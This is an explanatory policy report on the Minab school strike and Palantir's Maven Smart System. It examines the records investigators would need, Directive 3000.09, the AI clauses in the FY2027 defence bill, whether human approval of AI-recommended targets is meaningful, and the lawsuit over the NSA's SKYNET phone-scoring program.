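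CNN's account of the alerts is hard to reconcile with the account of staff waiting for a warning that never came. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in another program and MSS imported the entries without them, or if different people saw different screens. If MSS dropped the alert, somebody's choice about what to import or display contributed to the strike, even though every program worked as designed. If the alert was on the commander's screen, the software worked and a person overrode the alert.

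There are other ways in which software might have contributed, and each would leave different evidence:

- A vision model might have labelled the building as military. Nothing reported so far suggests this, because the wrong label was already in the database. The model's stored output for the site would settle it.
- The recommendation software might have moved the site up the list. An investigator would need the ranking and its criteria, and would have to ask whether planners would have chosen the site anyway. The Guard's navy was already high on Central Command's list of priorities.
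- A language model might have summarised the file and left out its date or a caveat. The prompt, the answer and the documents the model received would show this.
- Staff might have checked less because they believed MSS was checking for them. Logs of the software's output could look perfect in this case. Investigators would have to ask staff what they expected MSS to do, and compare how often staff rejected targets with and without it.

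The first day's other targets are also evidence. If commanders approved, say, 300 out of 300 flagged sites, the alert had become a formality. If they rejected 250 but approved Minab, somebody probably judged this site individually and should be able to explain why.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to MSS that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. It has already caught some. The addition suggests that MSS had no equivalent check in February, although some of its users thought it did. It also weakens the view that the lesson of Minab is simply to use less AI. Some targeting experts would like software to compare target files automatically with public sources such as Google Maps, which might have flagged the school for a person to review.

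### Which records exist

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs records from before, during and after the decision:

| Record | What it would show | Is it known to exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | What the database held about the site when staff approved it, and when someone last verified it | In part: investigators found the 2019 remark, and alerts about old data imply stored dates |
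| Model version | Which vision or language model handled the site | Not public |
| Score or rank | Why MSS recommended the site for the first day | Not public |
| User action | Who opened the entry, what the screen displayed and for how long | Not public |
| Override | Who set aside an alert, when and why | Probably, since a senior officer had to approve; not published |
| Legal advice | What the lawyer knew about the building and told the commander | Not public |
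| Damage assessment | What the missiles hit | Yes, the first two of three stages |
| Interviews | What staff remember and what they expected of MSS | Yes, but Central Command restricts access |

An investigator needs the model and the data from February together. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission that small changes in the input can make a statistical AI system produce very different results, Military Times reported. Running the Minab site through today's model and a corrected database would therefore not reproduce what staff saw at the time.

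US intelligence files information on each target under a "basic encyclopedia" number, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). If analysts had to enter that number in every tool, a program could match a remark made in any of them with the target's official entry. This would have helped as much before the strike as after it.

The damage assessment is also incomplete. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that staff finished the first two stages within a week, and that these indicated US responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the imagery and other intelligence. A US official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace this stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of CNN's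 sources said that both could have gone ahead.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered that separate investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. But Central Command, which had carried out the strike, received the findings in April and controlled who could read the evidence. CNN's sources said that only a handful of officers could, although the interviews might have helped commanders still attacking targets in Iran avoid similar mistakes.

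In October, sources said that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, though officials say it has been all but complete for months. Because the 30 days start at completion, the Pentagon could delay the deadline by not declaring the work finished.

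### The responsibility-gap argument

The worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for such a strike is known as the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The argument assumes that people can fairly be blamed only if they could have foreseen the harm and had enough control to prevent it. When a machine's behaviour is unpredictable and dozens of people each contribute a little, perhaps no one meets both conditions. It would then be unfair to blame the commander, but if nobody is blamed, the victims get no account of who was responsible.

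Minab seems to fit this argument well. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 had no control over a strike seven years later. The later reviewers may have assumed correcting the entry was someone else's job. The officials who let MARS fall behind had never heard of the school, and the officer who produced the coordinates used the data the responsible agency had supplied. Palantir's engineers did not write the entry, and the commander who approved the target may have believed it was a naval base.

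An outdated database entry is nevertheless a weak case for the argument, because it is one of the most predictable failures in targeting. If the entry shows a date, anyone can see how old it is. The Pentagon had also dealt with this problem before. In the mid-2010s, staff found that some targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old and worked double shifts to update it. From 2017, they spent more than a year updating critical information on several thousand targets in North Korea.

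A commander who overrides an alert about old data doesn't know there is a school at the site, but does know that nobody has recently checked what is there, and can wait or choose another target. Both conditions for blame are then met, at least for taking the risk. If CNN's sources are right, there is no responsibility gap at this step. If the alert never reached the commander, the case against the commander is weaker, and whoever decided that MSS would not display it is more to blame. Without records of the override and of what the screen showed, outsiders cannot tell whether the commander saw the alert.

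The standard reply to the argument is that commanders and states remain responsible whatever tools they use. Just Security reads existing law this way but accepts that AI can make responsibility harder to apply in practice. US targeting doctrine likewise makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

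Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued within two weeks of the strike that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran similarly concluded that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

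For outdated data, this reply is stronger than the responsibility-gap argument, but it applies better to the state than to a single commander. A commander can answer for ignoring an alert or skipping a check, but it would be unfair to also hold that person responsible for a database neglected for two decades or for two tools that nobody connected. The state can answer for all of it because the analysts, agencies and command act on its behalf. It can also admit the error and compensate families without first finding a single culprit.

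The reply assumes that somebody can hold the state to account. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The United States can be fully responsible in law while the families in Minab receive neither an explanation nor compensation. This problem differs from the one the philosophers described because it would remain even if investigators had identified every person who contributed.

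### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon had built a programme partly to prevent and investigate such mistakes. It adopted a plan for civilian harm mitigation and response in 2022, after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Around 200 people once worked on the programme, about 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to ProPublica figures cited by Straight Arrow News. Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the centre.

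In May 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general published a review of the programme. According to Military Times, the review found that the programme had lost staff or seen them reassigned, that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff across several teams was cut by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts.

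One investigation can explain only one strike. With records of many strikes in the data platform, analysts could see whether old data, a particular model or hurried approvals recurred in the strikes that went wrong. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, asked at the same congressional hearing how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which the law does not specifically require.

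The mistakes behind Minab involved the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, Central Command's planning and Palantir's software, so no single office could have corrected them all. The steering committee was important because its senior officials could at least have told each office what to fix.

ProPublica reports that current and former members of the programme think it impossible to know whether a full team would have saved the school, though they believe it would have brought quicker inquiries and more openness. The centre had also barely begun work when the cuts came. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told The Intercept (2026) that the centre's staff had "minimal time to show value". A group of lawmakers sent the Pentagon 20 questions about the programme, with answers due by 9 July. One question was why the department had not cooperated with the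 inspector general.

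## Directive 3000.09 and the US defence bill for 2027: rules written by the Pentagon and by Congress

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on AI and the use of force, probably didn't apply to the Maven Smart System (MSS), the software that recommended the school in Minab as a target. The directive covers autonomous weapons, while MSS recommends targets to people. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. By 10 June, committees in both houses of Congress had approved defence bills with their own rules on military AI.

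### What the directive requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. Under its terms, designers must build an autonomous weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever it uses force. Liang notes that this standard has lacked a clear definition, which makes it hard to show that a weapon has failed it. Some vagueness is defensible, because a ship's gun that shoots down missiles within seconds needs a different kind of supervision from a drone that searches a district for launchers.

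The directive also requires realistic tests, training for operators and a legal review. Its strongest control is a senior review in two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before the weapon is fielded, the same officials review it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent, but not the legal review. An approved weapon needs a new approval if later changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings undermine the basis of the original approval.

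All of these reviewers are Pentagon officials, and the Pentagon has published no list of the weapons they have approved or rejected. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The Patriot's auto-fire mode is probably one of these systems.

### Why decision support mostly falls outside it

MSS is not a weapon under the directive, because it can't fire anything. Building the same software into a weapon would not necessarily trigger the senior review either. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank the selected ones, all without senior review. MSS does much the same when it draws a yellow box and proposes ways to strike what is inside.

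The directive's test is therefore whether a person selects the target, however little that person examines it. An officer who clicks "accept" on 50 yellow boxes in a row has formally selected 50 targets.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes what this leaves out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. During the war with Iran, he says, planners used AI to decide which targets to attack, with what, and how. In conventional planning, many specialists work on these questions and check each other's work. Software may consider the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches its decision.

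Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for the Pentagon to update its definitions because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Clearer definitions would help with borderline weapons but would do little about MSS unless the Pentagon also extended its rules to software that isn't a weapon.

### The rewrite ordered in June

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite the directive. No new directive has appeared in public reporting since then, although the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it. If it has not, the 2023 text presumably still applies.

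The memorandum alone doesn't show whether the new rules will be stricter. The Pentagon could extend the senior review to targeting software, or it could shorten or abolish the review. Supporters of the existing review therefore have a reason to want it written into law.

### The two bills compared

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year. The act sets policy for the armed forces and authorises spending, while separate appropriations acts provide the money. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 5 June, and the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own five days later. Just Security and Liang describe the main AI clauses:

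| Subject | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting (section 1647) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force (section 1524) |
| Human role | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | The Pentagon must write rules on human responsibility and intervention |
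| Risk categories | Two tiers, each with a required level of human judgment | The Pentagon must devise categories |
| Tests and reviews | Reviews before development and fielding, an updated legal review and tests in realistic conditions | The Pentagon must write rules on testing |
| Records | Data and logic used in target selection | The Pentagon must write rules on auditability and traceability |
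| Incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (section 1502) |
| Chain of command | Regulations that keep force under a clear, accountable human chain (section 1653) | No separate clause |
| Prohibited uses | Nuclear launch, some domestic surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment | No equivalent list |

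The Senate committee would set most of these rules itself, whereas the House would mainly tell the Pentagon which subjects its rules must cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticises the House draft for not strengthening requirements for human control. The advocacy group is right that section 1524 sets no standard that a system could fail. Under it, the Pentagon could add a chapter on traceability to the directive and still decide that a short log was enough.

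But the House clause covers decision support more clearly. Its committee-stage wording, listed as section 1513 in JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), already covered software that supports decisions or makes recommendations. A House subcommittee also named operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendations as covered uses. MSS helps with all four. Clark says the measure would be a "big change". The phrase "materially influence" limits its scope, and the Pentagon would have to interpret that phrase. For example, a map filter that hides every detection scored below 0.8 influences which targets an officer considers, but a programme office might call it a display preference.

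The Senate text fits weapons better than software that makes recommendations. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as being able to supervise, intervene in or end "the use of force by the system". A Patriot battery uses force, but MSS does not. Government lawyers could therefore argue that this part of the definition means little for MSS, even though section 1647 also covers AI used in targeting. The definition also requires that a commander or operator be able to ensure that the law is followed and to understand the operational context.

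People can have all of these abilities without using them. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was able to reject any of them. A rule that combined the House's coverage with the Senate's duties would be stronger than either bill, particularly if it also required evidence that people used their power to intervene.

Both bills also encourage more military AI. The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it, and the House bill includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists another clause that could affect configuration, a strategy for connecting the data ontologies behind the services' shared maps. If the strategy sets which definitions take priority, it could determine whether "launcher" means the same thing in different commands' systems.

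### Where the Senate's clauses came from

Liang traces most of the Senate text to a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats, introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. The two tiers come from that bill and are based on how much human judgment a system needs to limit the risk to US personnel and civilians.

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" also appears in Senator Mark Kelly's bill of 4 June, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kelly developed his proposal with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and the committee used substantial parts of it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly added the provision to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. His bill would also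 require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. The committee also adopted a separate proposal by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton to assess whether AI makes military staff lose essential skills. Such a loss would weaken oversight, because an analyst who no longer practises identifying launchers is less able to notice when the software is wrong.

The three prohibited uses match those in Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026). Her bill would let the defense secretary waive the ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without appropriate human judgment, but only in extraordinary circumstances and if the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing similar work. The committee removed the waiver, which made the prohibition stricter. This presumably also removed the comparison with human error rates, a version of which could have been useful for decision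 support.

A law that set such a test would have to limit each type of error separately, because an official could otherwise pass or fail the same model by choosing which errors to count. Suppose that analysts working alone in the invented district of 10,000 objects would miss 20 of the 100 launchers and mislabel 50 of the 9,900 other objects. At its lower threshold, the model misses only 10 launchers but mislabels 99 other objects. At its higher threshold, it misses 30 and mislabels about 10. Each setting produces fewer errors of one type than the analysts make, but more of the other. On total errors, the model would pass at the higher threshold, with about 40 against the analysts' 70, and fail at the lower one, with 109.

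Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), went further on responsibility. It would have the Pentagon designate one accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. Section 1653 of the committee's bill similarly requires a clear chain of command, but that chain can contain many people. Schiff's bill would also require tests in places with a realistic civilian presence and, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*, protect whistleblowers.

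Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that staff escalate uncertain or abnormal outputs for further human review. Ukraine's software does something similar by marking doubtful identifications in orange. Gillibrand also wanted to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The committee banned it only from decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, so software could still help choose what a nuclear weapon would hit.

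### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The AI clauses have not yet become law, mainly because of disputes over other matters. On 14 July a Senate motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Such motions need 60 votes. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the result to Democrats' opposition to the Iran war. The House passed its version on 22 July, though most House Democrats voted against it for the same reason, as Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

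House and Senate staff have been working on a compromise since September, although the full Senate never passed its bill. The law firm Holland & Knight, in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), expected the four leaders of the armed services committees to begin negotiating the remaining disputes in the second half of November. Its list of major issues includes total spending, Iran, shipbuilding and the Pentagon's new name, but not AI. Negotiators may therefore find the AI clauses easy to agree on, or easy to trade away because few outsiders are watching. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for robust rules in the final text.

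On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a vote on a large package that may include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that the text might come out over the following weekend. As of 4 December, it was not known which AI clauses had survived.

The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses, so a delay might lead to stricter AI rules, but Congress would have to start again with a new bill. Holland & Knight still considers enactment likely. Trump vetoed the defence act for 2021, and Congress overrode the veto. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, has said he is unsure whether Trump would sign this one.

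### What happens when someone lowers a threshold

The value of these clauses for configuration depends on whether they would catch an ordinary change. Suppose that an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which manages Maven's vision models, changes the "launcher" threshold in the invented district from the higher setting to the lower one. The model finds 20 more launchers, but its false detections rise from about 10 to 99. On Just Security's and Liang's descriptions of the bills, the duties would probably be these:

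| Rule | Review of the change | Record of the change | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | None, because MSS is not a weapon | None | None |
| Senate section 1647 | Only if the Pentagon counts the new setting as a new system or a new fielding | Probably, if the "logic" of target selection includes the threshold | No duty described |
| Senate section 1653 | None | None specifically | No duty described |
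| House section 1524 | Depends on the Pentagon's new policy | Probably, in some form | No duty described |
| House section 1502 | None | Only if someone reports an incident or a vulnerability | No duty described |

The Senate's record-keeping clause would help investigators most. If the stored record of a nominated target included the score, the threshold at the time and the model version, they could see, for example, that a crane scored 0.65 and appeared only because someone had lowered the threshold to 0.6. They would also need to know who lowered it and why, which a log of changes to settings would show but a file on each target might not.

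Section 1647's review is less certain to apply. Officials would assign MSS or one of its models to a risk tier based on how it worked when they reviewed it. The change would make each detection much less likely to be correct, but the model's code would be the same and the system would stay in the same tier.

The incident repository might miss the effect entirely. When the model produces 99 false detections, it is behaving as its tests predicted, so none of them is obviously a failure or unintended behaviour. If one passes every check and leads to a strike on a crane, somebody has to discover that the target was a crane before anyone can report it. Repositories are good at collecting unexpected events, but an expected error rate that someone has chosen to accept needs a different control, such as a duty to state the rate and get it approved.

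Requiring a new review after any material change would close much of the gap. The Pentagon already applies a similar test to defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth, in a memo of 28 September, told the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. For targeting software, the same test would not require a review of a new map colour, but probably would require one for a setting that multiplies false detections by ten. The Pentagon or Congress would have to set a numerical threshold for a material change, perhaps a doubling of expected errors, or each office would decide for itself what was material.

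None of this requires a report to Congress on every adjustment. Members could learn more from a quarterly classified list of material changes, with expected error rates before and after, than from thousands of separate notices. Coons and Reed's bill has a procedure for notifying Congress of exemptions for weapons that the secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. Gillibrand's bill would notify Congress of some high-consequence AI capabilities, with delays allowed for security. Both notices cover whole systems, so a lowered threshold would not appear in either.

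### Money, briefings and auditors

Congress can influence military AI without passing a clause about it, most powerfully through funding. Budgets are a crude way to control a system's settings, though. Members can refuse to pay for more MSS licences, but they can't raise a threshold by cutting the programme, and a smaller budget could reduce the number of people who check the results.

A budget deadlock might affect MSS more than any of the AI clauses. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and Holland & Knight calls a year-long continuing resolution a distinct possibility. Such a resolution generally keeps spending near the previous year's level. For 2027, the Pentagon has requested roughly eight times what it planned to spend in 2026 on the budget programme that pays for MSS licences. Unless Congress made an exception, a year-long resolution would postpone most of that expansion, even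 if no legislator had objected to the software.

Closed briefings let members of Congress ask about classified details. The Senate bill would require one on the Pentagon's plans for wider use of AI and on its evaluation of real-time audit capabilities, which could in principle show changes as they happen. But the Pentagon chooses what to present, and members who hear something alarming usually can't repeat it in public. The Senate also wants leverage over officials who ignore its requests. According to Field, its bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This penalty is small, but it affects the officials personally and doesn't take money from the troops.

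The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine records itself and publishes much of its work, but it can't order a department to fix anything. After GAO warned in 2020 about the targeting database later involved in the Minab strike, Congress did not make sure that the replacement arrived on time. The Senate bill would have GAO study whistleblower protections and nondisclosure agreements at the Pentagon. Both studies could help someone who knows about a bad setting to report it, although neither is about targeting software.

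According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, section 6602, one of the intelligence provisions in the defence act for 2026, requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. NGA is an intelligence agency, so this duty should cover the vision models behind the yellow boxes. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which now runs MSS, is not an intelligence agency, so the law might not require anyone to evaluate the screen that displays the models' labels.

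Duties set by statute can also go unmet for lack of staff. The 2026 act created a steering committee on advanced AI, made up of senior Pentagon officials. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and warns that its busy members might delegate the work to people with less authority. The committee could then deliver the required report without resolving the difficult disagreements.

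The Pentagon's testing office faces a similar problem. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the weapons programmes would judge whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. Section 1647 would have it check that AI systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two thirds, Liang reports. At the same cost per test, the office could do a third of its present work, even before taking on any new AI systems. It might save money by relying on the developers' own results, but then its judgement would no longer be independent.

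Congress sets the final budget, so it could restore the money. That decision may matter as much as the wording of section 1647, because a requirement for realistic tests is of little use without funds to photograph cranes in snow, under netting and beside real launchers, or to watch tired analysts check the results.

Committee chairs can also hold hearings and demand documents. Holland & Knight reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, once they take over in January. A chair with subpoena power could ask for the error rates and change logs of Maven's models even if the AI clauses fail. The Pentagon would probably resist releasing operational details, and the inquiry would end if the chair lost interest.

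### The case for speed

The Pentagon argues that fixed rules delay equipment that troops need and soon become outdated. Hegseth's September memo on drone defences applies the argument about delay. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information, and the secretary's front office must be told of any request that an official has not answered within 30 days. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

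This is reasonable for drone defence. A base without a jammer may soon lose people, and misusing a jammer is usually less deadly than a missile strike on the wrong building. But if officials must explain only their refusals, a hurried reviewer will find it safer to approve. The case for quick approval is also weaker when the system produces lists of targets. Staff had years to update the entry for the school in Minab, so a review of how MSS displayed old data need not have delayed an urgent decision.

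Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but worries that Congress will not loosen restrictions fast enough as the technology improves. For instance, a rule that requires a person to confirm every detection could lead to more deaths if software became much better than people at recognising launchers. The slow progress of the 2027 bill gives his concern some support.

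However, Pentagon rules also go out of date. The department took more than ten years to update the first version of Directive 3000.09, in 2023, while Congress can amend its rules in every annual defence act. And some rules depend very little on the technology. A duty to record who changed a threshold, when and why would suit language models as well as it would have suited the hand-written decision trees of the 1970s.

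The Pentagon has accepted such a duty for software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that requires teams using AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. People must also review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The instruction calls AI-assisted development a major gain in speed and quality, so the Pentagon evidently didn't expect record-keeping to cancel the benefit. But the instruction covers only how teams build programs, and doesn't require analysts to record how they configure a program for targeting.

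A sensible rule would also treat major and minor changes differently. If the Pentagon required three senior officials to approve every software release, a team working at the pace of Ukraine's Delta, about one release every 12 days, would spend much of its time waiting. Logging all changes automatically, and requiring an independent test only for those that materially affect detections or rankings, would be far less of a burden.

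### What a final human approval proves

Most of the proposals rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that 75% of Americans it polled wanted decisions on lethal force to involve meaningful human judgment "rather than being left entirely to AI systems". With Lavender and MSS, the usual arrangement fell between those two extremes, with software supplying the list and a person approving it. The poll doesn't show how much checking the public would expect from that person.

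The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't advance bills, took up military AI in September 2026. Joseph Chapa said there that small changes in the input can alter a system's output. This makes a final approval less valuable, because the officer sees only one result. If the system labels an object a launcher but would have labelled it a crane in a slightly different photograph, the officer can't tell that from a single confident label. Showing how the result varies across several images would help more than adding another signature.

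At the hearing, Steven Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon verifies its strikes after approving them. Without such checks, a commander can't learn whether officers approve good targets or merely approve quickly. Amanda Klasing's proposal to report AI's involvement in civilian casualties would let Congress look for patterns, but "involvement" would need a definition, since MSS is now used in so much of the targeting process that almost every strike might count.

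Just Security raises a related objection, that the Senate proposals specify little about how much time, information and independence an operator needs, and concentrate on the decision to use force. By then, software may already have influenced which places the military watched, which objects it labelled and which it ranked highest. An officer who decides carefully whether to use force may still never see a launcher that the model missed. None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before a system enters use, or an investigation afterwards of how AI contributed to such harm. Kelly's bill would at least give the Pentagon's civilian-harm office a basis in law.

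The critics are right that an approval on file is weak evidence of judgement, since the paperwork looks the same whether officers catch most errors or few. But human approval does give someone the authority to stop an attack, and a good analyst does catch errors. The Pentagon could measure how many by having testers secretly add 100 known false detections to an exercise and count how many the officers reject. If they reject 90, the approval is a real safeguard at that pace of work, but if they reject only 10, it is mostly a formality.

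The Senate bill moves a little in this direction, because it would require training in how to question, override and disengage the software. A test of this kind, repeated at the speed of a real campaign, would show whether officers use what they have learned. It would also produce a number that Congress could ask for in a closed briefing and that would not reveal any targets.

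## Kareem v. Haspel: asking a court to review a target list

In March 2017 two journalists asked a federal court in Washington to take them off a list of people they said the United States was trying to kill. Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, a Syrian and Pakistani citizen, had run Al Jazeera's bureau in Islamabad and had twice interviewed Osama bin Laden. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who had lived mostly in New York, went to Syria in 2012 to report on the war. Their complaint, *Zaidan v. Trump* (2017), alleged that algorithms had singled them out because their work brought them into contact with militants.

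The government has never confirmed that either man was on such a list. "Kill List" is an informal name for the people the government believes it may kill or capture under the law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion*. In 2013 President Obama issued guidance on how agencies should nominate people and how senior officials should review them. Only the president could approve the killing of an American.

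Kareem inferred that he was on the list because five explosions occurred near him between June and August 2016. One destroyed his team's vehicle and overturned the pick-up truck he was sitting in, and another hit his office building and killed three civilians. Some critics accused him of acting as a propagandist for the jihadists he interviewed, according to Lawfare's *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF*. He denied any link to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Zaidan could not point to an attack, but a leaked document included his name.

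### How SKYNET scored phones

The document came from files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) slides describe an attempt to find al-Qaeda's couriers from their phone use.

The analysts searched about 55 million selectors (here, phone identifiers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person can have several phones, so this is not a count of people. For each phone they calculated 80 features from call and location records, such as how much it travelled and how many calls it received a day. They had only seven phones belonging to known couriers. They trained a program on six of these and a sample of ordinary phones, checked how highly it scored the seventh, and repeated the test, leaving out a different courier phone each time.

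A simple method, which compared each phone with the average courier's, wrongly flagged at least 20% of ordinary phones when set to find half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, cut that rate to 0.18%. The analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and added them to the training data. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

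| | Known couriers only | With phones from reports added |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers missed | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| False alarms per 100,000 phones | 180 | 8 |
| False alarms among 55 million phones | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Flagged phones that are couriers', if there are 100 couriers' phones | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 90 |

The two rates come from the slides, but the figure of 100 couriers' phones is invented. The problem is the same as in the invented district, except that ordinary phones here outnumber couriers' phones by more than half a million to one, instead of 99 to one.

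The rates are uncertain. The analysts tested on 100,000 phones, so 0.008% means about eight false alarms. If the program found four of the seven couriers, the share it would find in general could plausibly be from 18% to 90%. A specialist quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* thought the random forest was a good method but the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative. The added phones may also have inflated the program's measured performance. If the analysts counted those phones as test cases, the program was scored on finding the same travel patterns the analysts had used to choose them.

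The analysts concentrated on the phones with the highest scores, so the 99,000 false alarms do not mean that 99,000 people were put on a target list, let alone killed. A list of 500 phones can contain at most 500 mistakes. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The ranking therefore did find phones that interested the agency, but that interest was based on earlier suspicions.

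The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore was probably Zaidan's. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. He has "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well use a phone much as their couriers do, and the records show where a phone went but not why. It is unclear whether the membership label came from the program or from other intelligence.

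### Where each doctrine stops a case

To find out what cut-off the NSA used, or whether a high score could put someone on the Kill List, the journalists needed a judge to order the government to produce evidence. Any of three legal doctrines can end a case before that happens:

| Doctrine | What it requires | What the judge has usually seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The person suing has suffered, or is about to suffer, a real injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy | The complaint and public facts |
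| Political question | The dispute turns on law that judges can apply, rather than on a policy choice that belongs to the president or Congress | The complaint, public rules and legal arguments |
| State secrets privilege | The parties can argue the case without information that would endanger national security | Officials' sworn explanations of the danger, some of them secret |

Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on standing and political questions in June 2018. She let Zaidan cite the leaked slides over the government's objection that they were classified. But she dismissed his claims for lack of standing, because he had not shown a link between SKYNET and the Kill List. He had not named anyone the United States attacked after SKYNET flagged them.

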